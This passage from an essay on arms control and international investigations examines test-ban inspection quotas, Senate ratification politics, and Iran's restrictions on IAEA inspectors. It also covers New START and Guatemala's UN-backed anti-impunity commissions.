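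By the spring of 1963 the Americans and British were asking for seven inspections. Their message to Khrushchev, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, attributed the remaining gap to "two different lines of reasoning". A newspaper report from that April, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, described a compromise believed to be 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. The West could presumably have saved some for a suspicious year. But Khrushchev was already hinting that he might withdraw his offer of two or three.

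The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed in August 1963, did not cover underground tests, so it needed no inspectors. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff could still carry out most of the tests they wanted, and they supported the treaty on conditions that included a vigorous programme of underground testing. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) describes Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democratic senator, as a crucial endorser.

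### Who decides what is adequate

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher has argued that "adequate" verification is a political judgement. Seismology and arithmetic can be used to estimate how often seven inspections would catch a cheat, as in the table above, but not to establish whether 23 per cent is enough. That depends on how much a single secret test would matter, how likely Moscow was to try one and how much one wanted the treaty. A senator who thought that only a long series of tests would help the Soviet Union could accept fewer inspections than one who feared even a single test.

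If Gallagher is right, Senate votes on treaties should often not match the quality of their verification, and the American record partly supports this. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which had a sensor network and on-site inspections, by 51 votes to 48. According to Kreps and colleagues, every Democrat who voted supported it, but only 7 per cent of Republicans did. Four years later the Senate approved the Moscow Treaty on deployed warheads with no votes against, although the treaty had no inspections of its own and relied on those of START I. New START, which had a newly negotiated inspection system, passed in 2010 by only 71 to 26.

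Other factors make these votes hard to interpret. Opponents in 1999 also doubted that the United States could keep its warheads reliable without testing them, and relations with Russia worsened between the Moscow Treaty and New START. In other cases, technical work seems to have mattered. The American demand in the early 1960s fell partly because seismologists concluded that fewer Soviet earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions. Two treaties limiting the size of underground explosions were signed in 1974 and 1976, but the Senate did not vote on them until 1990, when it approved them 98 to 0. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) recounts that, in the meantime, joint experiments had led both countries to new conclusions about how well their instruments could measure nuclear tests. The Cold War was also ending, so it is hard to say how much the experiments contributed.

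Gallagher's argument seems right about the standard that senators apply, but less complete about how they reach it. Better evidence can remove a technical objection. Opponents then have to defend their political objection, and they may still win. Egel and Vaynman add that domestic pressure for more transparency than compliance requires can undermine an agreement. A senator who insists on 20 inspections in Russia may make the treaty unacceptable to Russian generals, and possibly to American ones.

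### The Senate and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention came to the Senate with two advantages. A Republican administration had completed the negotiations, and the American chemical industry, whose plants inspectors would visit, supported it. Opponents could still attack its verification provisions. In 1994 the director of the CIA, James Woolsey, told senators that he couldn't claim high confidence in detecting violations, especially small ones. In September 1996 the Clinton administration called off a vote it expected to lose.

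On 24 April 1997, five days before the Convention came into force, the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26, with all 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans in favour. Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee and the treaty's main opponent, had let it reach the floor shortly after the administration agreed to fold the government's arms control agency into the State Department, a reorganisation he had long demanded.

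The Senate attached 28 conditions and struck out five others. One of those five would have required the president to certify that American intelligence had high confidence in its ability to detect militarily significant violations. After Woolsey's testimony, a president probably could not have certified this. The majority supported the treaty even though it knew the checks would miss some violations.

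Two of the 28 conditions directly affected inspectors. One required the government to obtain a warrant if a site's owner refused entry. A routine visit would need only an administrative warrant, but a challenge inspection would need a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The other condition prohibited sending samples collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad.

In October 1998 Congress passed the law that put the Convention into effect at home. It repeated the ban on exporting samples and made it an offence to obstruct an authorised inspection. It also barred staff of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies from accompanying inspectors, so companies didn't have to fear that a chemical weapons inspection would lead to a fine for an unrelated violation. The president could refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States if he determined that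 the inspection might threaten national security.

The warrants probably weaken the Convention least, because its text already allows a host to take account of constitutional limits on searches, though an American judge might not accept a foreign government's suspicion as probable cause. The ban on exporting samples weakens it more. The Convention calls for analysis on site where possible and requires at least two approved laboratories to examine any samples that leave. Some approved laboratories are American and presumably competent, but under the ban a government that suspects the United States of cheating would have to rely on American chemists for the answer.

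The US president's power to refuse a challenge inspection goes beyond what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, since Article IX gives the host country no right to refuse one. No president had needed to use this power by 2025, but any other country could pass the same law, and American diplomats would then have weak grounds to object.

Whether these concessions won acceptance depends partly on when Congress made them. In April 1997 the treaty passed the Senate with seven votes more than the 67 it needed, and the conditions on warrants and samples may well have won over more than seven Republicans. The power to refuse inspections came 18 months later, when the United States was already a member, so it can't have influenced that vote. At most it made the later law easier to pass. The delay also did some damage, because international inspectors did not begin visiting American industrial plants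 until 2000, about three years after they had started in other countries.

There is still a good case for the bargain as a whole. Russia ratified the Convention in November 1997, after the United States had joined, and might have hesitated longer if the Americans had stayed out. The exceptions also left the checks on declared weapons intact, and in 2023 the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile under international supervision. The exceptions mainly hamper searches for undeclared weapons, where the Convention was already weakest.

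### Who can sell an agreement

Americans often say that only Richard Nixon could have gone to China, because nobody suspected a lifelong anti-communist of being soft on communism. Kreps and colleagues use a formal model and the histories of four nuclear treaties to show why this might be true and how a dovish leader can overcome this disadvantage.

In the model, a country spends a share m of its resources on the military and its rival spends a share mF. A politician values the result as

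(1 − m) + g × m/(m + mF)

The first part is what remains for other uses. The second is the country's share of whatever the two states are competing over, weighted by g, which is higher for hawks. Suppose that both states spend 25 per cent and a treaty would cut this to 16 per cent. With invented values of g, the payoffs are:

| | No treaty | Both states cut | Rival cheats and stays at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
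| Dovish president (g = 0.64) | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Undecided senator (g = 1) | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.23 |
| Hawkish president (g = 1.2) | 1.35 | 1.44 | 1.31 |

The senator wants the treaty only if the rival will comply, but the president has better intelligence than she does. A hawkish president would lose by signing a treaty that the rival meant to break, so his signature reassures her. A dovish president wants to cut spending anyway and gains even if the rival cheats, so the senator can't judge from his signature whether the treaty is safe.

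A senator can instead follow a hawkish colleague who specialises in defence and knows what the president knows. The president can win this colleague's endorsement by offering a concession, usually more military spending in an area the treaty doesn't cover. The endorsement is still informative, even though everyone knows about the concession, because the specialist would demand more to endorse an unsafe treaty and the other senators can see how much the president gave. Kreps and colleagues use the term "ratification premium" for the extra concessions that dovish presidents have to make.

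Nixon conceded little to win the support of his defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs for the 1972 agreements. He backed a new submarine and a new bomber, which his national security adviser later said the administration had been determined to build anyway. Jimmy Carter had much more trouble with SALT II. Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat whom colleagues trusted on defence, demanded real increases of 4 to 5 per cent in the military budget, while Carter had requested 3 per cent. In December 1979 Carter announced an increase of about 4 per cent. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and no increase could then have persuaded enough senators that the treaty was safe.

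Barack Obama promised $80 billion to modernise nuclear weapons when he submitted New START to the Senate, and later raised this to $85 billion over ten years. Jon Kyl, the Republican senator he had courted, withdrew his support anyway. The administration kept the offer and won Bob Corker's endorsement instead. George W. Bush had not needed a comparable funding commitment to get the Moscow Treaty ratified.

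Four treaties are a small sample, and the presidents who signed them dealt with Russia under different conditions. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that their model also can't distinguish a senator who fears Russia from one who wants to deny the president a victory. They leave out the military too, though they note that the Joint Chiefs' backing is necessary and sometimes insufficient. An anonymous Pentagon official wrote in 1979 that the chiefs were using SALT II as tacit leverage to strengthen American defences. Defence programmes offered in return for support should appeal to officers who care about budgets and autonomy, but they don't reassure officers who worry about what foreign inspectors will see.

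Survey experiments support the idea that hawks have an advantage with the public. In these experiments, people read a story about a fictional leader, and researchers vary only his reputation. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, found that hawks are better placed at home to begin a reconciliation with an enemy. However, the respondents were judging a general improvement in relations, and admitting a rival's officers to a missile base is a more specific and less familiar request.

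A hawk's advantage also depends on having voters to persuade. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that doves are better placed to make peace in autocracies, because they want cooperation and don't have to convince an electorate. He points to Mikhail Gorbachev, who dealt with Ronald Reagan, and Anwar Sadat of Egypt, who dealt with the hawkish Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin. Some autocrats answer to generals and party leaders, but Goldfien expects a hawk's reputation to count for little with them because they know foreign affairs themselves. The same ought to be true of generals in a democracy, who have their own information and so have less reason than a poorly informed senator to be reassured by a president's hawkish reputation.

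### Political change as an opening

Leaders with the right reputation may not be in office when an agreement is needed. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, looks instead at uncertainty about where the other country is heading. Her data cover about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. She argues that agreements become more likely when a rival state's domestic politics are volatile, for example after a change of leader or during public unrest, even if nobody knows whether the change is for the better.

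States that used to trust each other hedge by replacing an informal understanding with a written agreement and light monitoring, such as exchanging reports. States that expected each other to cheat may risk an agreement they would previously have rejected, but only with intrusive inspections.

An invented example shows how the second path works. Suppose Tarsia gains 4 from a treaty if Merovia complies and loses 10 if Merovia cheats. Inspections reduce the loss from cheating to 1, but Tarsia also loses 1 by carrying them out, whether or not Merovia cheats. If Tarsia is 90 per cent sure that Merovia will cheat, it expects to lose 1.5 even with inspections, so it stays out. After a change of government in Merovia, Tarsia lowers its estimate to 50 per cent. It now expects to gain 0.5 from a treaty with inspections and to lose 3 from one without them. If Tarsia thought the chance of cheating was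 only 10 per cent, it would expect to do slightly better without inspections.

Vaynman opens with the INF Treaty. When Reagan met his advisers in Miami on 10 September 1987, verification topped their list of unsettled issues. They argued over whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out what Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal meant for American policy.

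Goldfien would put more weight on Gorbachev's actual preferences, and the two explanations are hard to separate because the Soviet leadership had become both harder to predict and more willing to cooperate. The disagreement in the hotel room favours Vaynman's explanation, since the Americans were prepared to make a deal before they had settled what they thought of Gorbachev. But her argument is better at explaining why one state would demand inspectors than why the other state's army would admit them. Soviet political leaders first had to stop believing their generals' account of the danger.

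Negotiators should therefore have the text ready before a political opening comes. Working out the rules for entering a sensitive building can take years, and a new government may not last that long. Political change can also bring to power someone who wants the inspectors out.

### What surveys show about public support

Most Americans support arms control in general. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf found that 84 to 88 per cent supported arms control talks with Russia and China, although many worried that the two countries wouldn't comply and few knew much about specific agreements. When New START expired in February 2026, a YouGov poll found that 91 per cent favoured capping American and Russian arsenals, including 89 per cent of Trump voters. NTI, which works to reduce nuclear dangers, commissioned the poll with another group and reported it in *What Do Americans Love More than Apple Pie?*

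This support puts little pressure on anyone. Kreps and colleagues cite a Pew survey from December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START, in which 83 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about the treaty. Someone who favours a cap on warheads may still dislike having Russian officers measure missiles in Montana.

Opinions of foreign courts vary much more between countries. In surveys in 2009 and 2011, roughly seven in ten people in Serbia had a negative view of the Yugoslavia tribunal, which had tried many Serbs. In Cambodia, the Human Rights Center at Berkeley interviewed about 1,000 adults in 2008 and again in 2010 about the court trying Khmer Rouge leaders. The share who knew nothing about the court fell from 39 to 25 per cent. In 2010, 83 per cent wanted the court to be involved, so some of them must have known very little about it. Polls in Kenya found majority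 support for trials in The Hague when the International Criminal Court's prosecutor named his suspects in 2010. Support was lower after two of those suspects won the presidency and deputy presidency in 2013, and it differed sharply between their followers and their opponents.

Public hostility doesn't necessarily lead a government to resist a court. Lovat (2020), in *International Criminal Tribunal Backlash*, defines backlash as intense and sustained government disapproval, together with aggressive steps to resist a court and remove its legal force. Public anger doesn't meet this definition if the government keeps cooperating. Lovat looks for the causes of backlash in the interests of powerful people at home, the attitude of outside powers and social pressure from abroad. Serbia's government arrested Ratko Mladić, the wartime commander of the Bosnian Serb army, in 2011 despite the unpopularity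 of the Yugoslavia tribunal, while it was seeking to join the European Union. South Africa's government, an early supporter of the International Criminal Court, turned against it although nobody had suggested that South Africans had committed crimes within the court's jurisdiction.

Surveys like these reveal even less about armies. If one adult in 100 is a soldier, a sample of 1,000 will include about ten, and fewer in practice because household interviewers don't usually enter barracks. If six of those ten supported a court, the true figure among soldiers could be anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent. The sample would probably contain no colonels, let alone the officer who keeps the logbooks. Soldiers may also give interviewers the answers they think their superiors would want. Researchers could survey officers separately if the army let them, but an army that dislikes outside scrutiny has little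 reason to agree.

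## When a state shuts out inspectors: Iran and New START

A legislature can vote to end inspections as well as to approve them. Iran's parliament voted to restrict the IAEA in December 2020 and again in June 2025. Inspectors have gone more than 17 months without seeing a stock of uranium that could, with further enrichment, supply about ten nuclear weapons. Russia closed its missile bases to American inspectors in the same period, but the United States could still watch them from space.

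### The law of December 2020

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted more monitoring than its basic safeguards agreement with the IAEA required. From January 2016 it applied the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and more information, and it let them into the workshops that made centrifuges. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions.

In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading Iranian nuclear scientist. Four days later parliament passed a law that ordered the government to enrich uranium to 20 per cent. It also ordered an end to all monitoring beyond the basic agreement unless relief from oil and banking sanctions came within about two months. President Hassan Rouhani said his government disagreed with the law and considered it harmful to diplomacy, but he had to carry it out, and officials who refused faced criminal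 penalties.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, flew to Tehran just before the deadline in February 2021 and negotiated a stopgap. Some cameras would keep recording for up to three months, but Iran would hold the recordings and hand them over only if the United States lifted sanctions. Otherwise, Iran would erase them. Many legislators thought even this broke the law, and they voted to refer Rouhani to the courts.

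The stopgap formally lapsed that June, though the cameras kept recording. In September Iran agreed to let inspectors service them, and Western governments dropped a planned resolution against Iran at the IAEA, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran* reports. The IAEA's 35-nation Board of Governors censured Iran in June 2022, and Iran then removed 27 cameras. The IAEA never obtained the recordings. Inspections of declared nuclear sites continued throughout because the basic agreement still applied.

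### The June 2025 strikes and the second law

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency that it had a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an immediate visit. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, so the inspectors cancelled the visit. The United States struck three sites on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. Iran's ambassador to the agency stressed that the IAEA itself had decided to leave (Najafi 2025, *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*). But on 2 July President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law that suspended cooperation with the agency.

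Iran's parliament barred cooperation with the IAEA until the country's nuclear sites and scientists were safe and other countries respected its right to enrich uranium. The Supreme National Security Council was to decide when those conditions were met. The president chairs the council, and its members include the foreign minister, the speaker of parliament, the intelligence minister and the country's top military commanders. The Supreme Leader must approve its decisions. Inspectors' visits had been fairly routine business for Iran's atomic energy organisation, but they now needed the consent of a council that includes the security institutions.

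In practice, Iran distinguished between bombed and undamaged sites. The IAEA judged that the strikes had affected eight of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities and spared 13. It couldn't classify the new plant at Isfahan because it didn't know exactly where the plant was. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power station in late August. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. For undamaged sites, the IAEA would give notice of its visits as before. For the bombed ones, Iran would first report on the buildings and the nuclear material "at the earliest possible time", according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

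The IAEA immediately gave notice of inspections at four undamaged facilities in Tehran and seven more inspections at Isfahan, but Iran at first admitted inspectors only to a research reactor in Tehran. By 12 November, inspectors had visited seven of the 13 undamaged facilities. Eight days later, Najafi told the Board that they had been to all of them, which was not yet true.

It had nearly become true by the following February. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) records at least one visit to every undamaged facility except an unfinished power station that contained no nuclear material. Some later press reports get this wrong. In November 2026, for example, the Associated Press described Bushehr as the only facility inspected since June 2025. Iran still sent no report on the bombed sites and let no inspectors into them.

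### Does the law bind the negotiators or serve them?

The IAEA holds that nothing can legally suspend a safeguards agreement. A state normally can't use its own legislation to justify breaking a treaty. But whoever negotiates with Iran still has to know whether its diplomats are unable or unwilling to open a site.

The 2020 law, passed over President Rouhani's objection, constrained the government by setting a deadline. His negotiators could agree to the stopgap only because Iran alone kept the camera recordings, which meant the IAEA gained no new information. This fits Putnam's account of how a leader's need for domestic approval limits what he can sign.

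The 2025 law gives officials much more discretion, and they have used it. According to JNS, Ali Larijani, the council's secretary, said on 20 October that Iran had cancelled the Cairo agreement. Inspectors were still visiting sites in Tehran around that time. On 11 November Iran wrote to the IAEA that any cooperation depended on the council. In the same letter, it noted that 11 inspections had taken place since August and suggested that a friendlier approach would make more possible. The Board passed a critical resolution on 20 November, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement that day. It still let inspectors into four more undamaged facilities by late January and another in February.

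Iran's leaders therefore seem to use the law mainly for bargaining. They can open a building when they want something in return, and otherwise cite the law to refuse. The law may still bind the foreign ministry. If Araghchi wanted to open the bombed sites, he would need the agreement of generals whose bases the same air forces had attacked, and outsiders can't see how the council is divided. The IAEA treated Araghchi's signature as an agreement on procedure, and it turned out to be little more than that. A negotiator in Grossi's position would do better to ask for a written decision by the council on named sites.

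### What inspectors lose when they leave

Before June 2025, inspectors were at Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They measured uranium and sealed containers, and cameras recorded the rooms between visits. If a seal was intact and the camera had recorded nobody near it, inspectors could still rely on the earlier measurement. The IAEA calls this unbroken record of where monitored material and equipment have been "continuity of knowledge".

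The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) gives the last figures, for 13 June 2025:

| Enriched uranium | Amount (kg) |
|---|---|
| Gas form, up to 2% uranium-235 | 2,391.1 |
| Gas form, up to 5% | 6,024.4 |
| Gas form, up to 20% | 184.1 |
| Gas form, up to 60% | 440.9 |
| Other forms | 834.4 |
| Total | 9,874.9 |

The IAEA's estimates of Iran's enriched uranium combine inspectors' measurements with Iran's declarations and the plants' past operating records. Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent and calculated the rest. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth within a month. It had already told Iran on 30 July 2025 that a check was overdue.

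Inspectors can't restore the record just by going back. The IAEA uses 25 kg of uranium-235 as its yardstick for one bomb, and about 42 kg of uranium at 60 per cent purity contains that much. If inspectors returned and found 400 kg, they would have recovered more than 90 per cent of the stock, but the missing 40.9 kg would be nearly enough for a bomb. Iran could say that bombing had destroyed it, and that might be true. Inspectors could compare samples from the rubble with the plant's records, but they couldn't work out from contaminated concrete exactly how many kilograms a crushed container had held. Seals and cameras covering the whole period would have left little doubt about what happened to the missing uranium.

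The record of equipment has a longer gap, because inspectors have not been inside the centrifuge workshops since February 2021. If a workshop could make 100 machines a month (an invented figure), after a year without monitoring Iran might have anywhere from none to 1,200 new ones. Counting the machines in a known plant would show only those that Iran had chosen to install there. Uranium enriched to 60 per cent is a short technical step from weapons grade, so even a small hidden plant could complete the enrichment.

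Satellite images have made up for little of the inspectors' lost access. By early February 2026 the IAEA had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent, but it could not tell what the vehicles were carrying. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the agency believes that more than 200 kg of the 60 per cent material remains at one site. If so, the location of about half the 60 per cent stock is unknown.

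### The second war and the refusals since

Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. Two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. The IAEA stopped all its inspections. It returned to Bushehr on 1 June but to none of the other sites that had reopened before the war.

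On 17 June Pezeshkian and President Trump signed a memorandum. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of a later report by Grossi, states that under a final agreement Iran's enriched uranium might be diluted where it was, under IAEA supervision. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*, Grossi took the memorandum to mean that Iran had to let inspectors in, while Tehran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal. This disagreement was still unresolved when Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. Later that month, an Iranian deputy foreign minister said that Iran was taking countermeasures. Iran has since ignored inspection notices for the research reactor and a laboratory in Tehran, both of which it had opened to inspectors the year before.

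The IAEA Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, on 9 September to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto action by the Council. Later that month, Pezeshkian said Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Grossi told the Security Council on 27 October that returning to the Cairo agreement could help with the bombed sites. Iran replied on 3 November that American threats had removed the conditions for normal inspections.

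On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said, citing Grossi, that no technical reason kept inspectors out. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr. Najafi answered that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect. On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections of sites under threat while refusing to condemn the attacks on them (*Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, The Times of Israel, 2026).

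Iran also argues that inspection is physically impossible at the bombed sites. In November 2025 Najafi said that they were probably contaminated inside and that even Iranian technicians couldn't work there safely. This was plausible in the first months but has become harder to believe. Satellite images have shown activity at some of the damaged plants, including Natanz and Fordow, so Iran can evidently send people there. Contamination also can't explain why Iran won't write a report about its uranium, or why it has closed an undamaged reactor in Tehran to inspectors.

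### Did inspections help the attackers?

Iran's more serious argument is that inspections help its enemies choose targets. It has accused Grossi of passing sensitive information about its facilities to the United States and Israel. Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff* repeats the accusation without offering evidence.

Both wars began just after the IAEA published findings against Iran. Israel attacked the day after the Board's resolution of June 2025, and the second war began the day after Grossi's report of 27 February 2026. The timing suggests that governments may have used the findings to justify an attack, but it doesn't show that inspectors supplied targets. Foreign governments had known about Natanz and Fordow for well over a decade, and American and Israeli intelligence had many other ways to study them.

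Iran has also pointed to a recent American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and warned that the money could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi replied that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information, but that promise can't prove that no inspector has ever leaked anything. The CIA's penetration of inspection teams in Iraq shows that Iran's fear is reasonable, though the IAEA is a different organisation and nobody has published proof that its staff spied in Iran. Grossi has also said repeatedly that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but Eslami wants an explicit condemnation.

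The danger exists even without a leak, however. Grossi's reports go to all Board members, including the United States, and the Board's resolution of November 2025 asked him to include the "locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels" of Iran's uranium. If inspectors entered the tunnels and did their job properly, a government that has bombed Iran twice would learn how much uranium survived and where it is. The reward offer suggests that Washington doesn't fully know this, so the information would probably be more useful to an attacker now than before June 2025.

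This is the transparency–security trade-off at its worst. Brazil could cover the centrifuges at Resende and show inspectors only the pipes, but Iran can't prove that it still has its uranium without letting inspectors find it. The IAEA could reduce the problem by reporting the quantities to the Board and keeping the locations to itself, much as the OPCW's secretariat does with the detailed evidence from its inspections. Iran would then have to trust the IAEA's staff but not the Board. Diluting the uranium under supervision, as the June memorandum envisaged, would go further, because the material would no longer be worth bombing or hiding.

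None of this shows that Iran is innocent. A government that had moved 100 kg of uranium to a secret workshop would also complain about targeting and keep the tunnels closed. Iran's response to an offer to keep the locations secret would be better evidence of its motives. Tabnak's introduction to the November report fairly notes that the IAEA found that it could not verify where the uranium went, which is different from finding that Iran diverted it.

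### New START

Russia gave a similar reason for keeping American inspectors away from its bases. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. Up to ten of these could be at operating bases, where inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design.

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to restart them in 2022, Russia refused, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions stopped its own inspectors from working on equal terms. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and it was absurd to expect Russia to let Americans inspect those bases. Russia promised to stay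 within the treaty's limits. No inspections had taken place for almost six years when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

American satellites could still count silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. Suppose that Russia has 100 missiles that can each carry four warheads and declares one on each. A satellite could not distinguish those 100 warheads from 400. If Russia secretly put four on 20 of the missiles, inspecting ten missiles at random would give about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one violation, while satellites alone would have almost no chance. In a compliance report published in January 2025, American officials could therefore say only that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit and might have exceeded it by a small number for parts of 2024.

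The United States could tolerate that uncertainty more easily than the uncertainty about Iran. In the example, the cheating adds 60 warheads, about 4 per cent of the limit, to a force that could already destroy any country. A new missile base takes years to build and is hard to hide, whereas 42 kilograms of uranium gas fits in a van and could give a country its first bomb. National intelligence can therefore replace inspectors for a while where the weapons are large and the limits are high, but it is a poor substitute where a small quantity of material is enough for a bomb.

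New START was also reciprocal, so the United States could withhold data and access in return. In 2023 it stopped sending Russia most of the data it had been providing under the treaty and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors, but Russia did not reopen its bases to inspection.

### What each response did to access

Governments and the IAEA have tried nearly everything on Iran:

| Response | Example | What happened to access |
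|---|---|---|
| Remote monitoring | Cameras, 2021–22 | Iran kept the recordings |
| Interim arrangement | Cairo agreement, September 2025 | Undamaged sites gradually reopened, but no bombed ones |
| Threat of censure | September 2021 | Iran let inspectors service the cameras |
| Censure | June 2022 and November 2025 | Iran removed cameras, then ended the Cairo agreement |
| Report to the Security Council | February 2006 and September 2026 | Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2006; in 2026 Bushehr remained the only open site |
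| UN sanctions | From 2006, and again from September 2025 | No full access in either period |
| Sanctions relief in a wider deal | January 2016 | Iran applied the Additional Protocol for five years |
| Force | June 2025 and February 2026 | Iran closed the bombed sites, then everything except Bushehr |

The table shows what followed each response, but the response did not always cause it. Governments tend to censure Iran when relations are already getting worse, and Iran might have removed the cameras without the censure. Undamaged sites kept reopening for more than four months after UN sanctions returned on 28 September 2025, so the return of sanctions did not close them.

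Sanctions contributed to the best period of access, because Iran accepted the 2015 deal partly to get rid of them. But they had been in place for years by then, and Iran opened up when other governments offered to lift them. In 2020 Iran's parliament instead cut access to win relief, and the United States gave none before the deadline.

Censure has a purpose even when it fails to get inspectors in. The American ambassador to the IAEA said in September 2026 that the vote was necessary to show that safeguards obligations "are not optional", and other states with nuclear programmes were presumably listening. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the same vote "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), because Russia and China would block any action. The threat of a vote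 in 2021 worked slightly better at getting inspectors in than the later votes did, but one success is thin evidence, and the concession was small.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating in June 2025, which inspections alone would not have done. People who favour force can argue that a destroyed plant doesn't need inspecting. But an unknown quantity of uranium enriched to 60 per cent remains, a fourth plant has not been inspected, and the strikes gave the government a better argument for secrecy. Whether Iran is now further from a bomb depends largely on facts that only inspectors could establish.

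Interim arrangements have the best record relative to what they require, but the 2021 arrangement between Iran and the IAEA could have been stronger. Iran alone held the recordings, so it could withhold them when the politics changed. The two sides could have encrypted the recordings and stored them in a third country, so that decrypting them required both parties. Neither side could then have destroyed or read them alone, although Iran could still have refused to cooperate. Negotiators could also write rules for interruptions into an agreement, including a date on which a pause ends unless both sides extend it. New START had no such date when the pandemic stopped its inspections, so Russia could keep them suspended by declining to restart them.

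## When an army resists outside investigators

Iran kept inspectors away from uranium that it could still move or dilute. Investigators of past killings want logbooks, radio messages and the names of the officers on duty. An army can withhold or destroy this evidence, and the officers who control it may themselves risk prosecution. But killings also leave witnesses, some of whom end up beyond the army's reach. Guatemala, Mexico and Sri Lanka have each resisted outside investigators, and Ukraine and Australia refused UN prison inspectors access for shorter periods.

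### Guatemala's first commission

Guatemala's civil war killed more than 200,000 people between 1960 and 1996, and a truth commission attributed 93 per cent of the human rights violations to state forces. After the war, networks of officers, officials and smugglers kept much of the power they had gained during it. *La CICIACS* (Granovsky-Larsen, 2018) describes attacks on people who investigated them. A coalition of Guatemalan groups recorded 387 attacks on human rights defenders between 1997 and September 2003, and 49 defenders were murdered. The target was investigating the armed forces in 101 of the attacks and the police in 14. These figures suggest why local groups wanted foreigners to take over the work. They don't show that soldiers were more dangerous to investigate than police, because nobody knows how many people were investigating each institution.

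The groups asked for an international commission. The UN considered their plan too weak and proposed a body, CICIACS (its Spanish initials), that could prosecute cases in Guatemalan courts without going through the attorney general. The government signed an agreement in January 2004. According to Cultural Survival's *Guatemala Court Rules Against UN-Led Human Rights Investigation*, the agreement would also have opened government and military files to the commission.

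Guatemala's new president and more conservative congress were sceptical of the CICIACS agreement. Two congressional committees recommended rejecting it, saying it took over the attorney general's powers and undermined sovereignty. On 6 August the Constitutional Court advised that Guatemala could not give an outside body independent powers to investigate and prosecute. *Options for Justice* (Witte and Duffy, 2018) adds that few people beyond human rights groups, the ombudsman and a handful of politicians supported CICIACS, and that conservatives portrayed the involvement of the US embassy and other foreigners as another attempt to keep Guatemala under international control.

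It is hard to tell whether the judges' objection was sincere. They owed their seats to the previous government, whose president had taken several of his closest advisers from the wartime army. But a judge could have written the same opinion either to protect officers or solely out of concern for the constitution. The way to find out was to propose the plan again without the power the court had objected to.

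### CICIG and its Guatemalan partners

In December 2005, Vice-President Eduardo Stein asked the UN for a new version that took account of the court's objections. A year later, Guatemala and the UN agreed to set up the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG). Under the agreement, CICIG could investigate and file criminal complaints, but Guatemalan prosecutors had to bring the case. CICIG could then join it as a complementary prosecutor, a role that already existed in Guatemalan law. The attorney general would appoint special prosecutors to work with CICIG.

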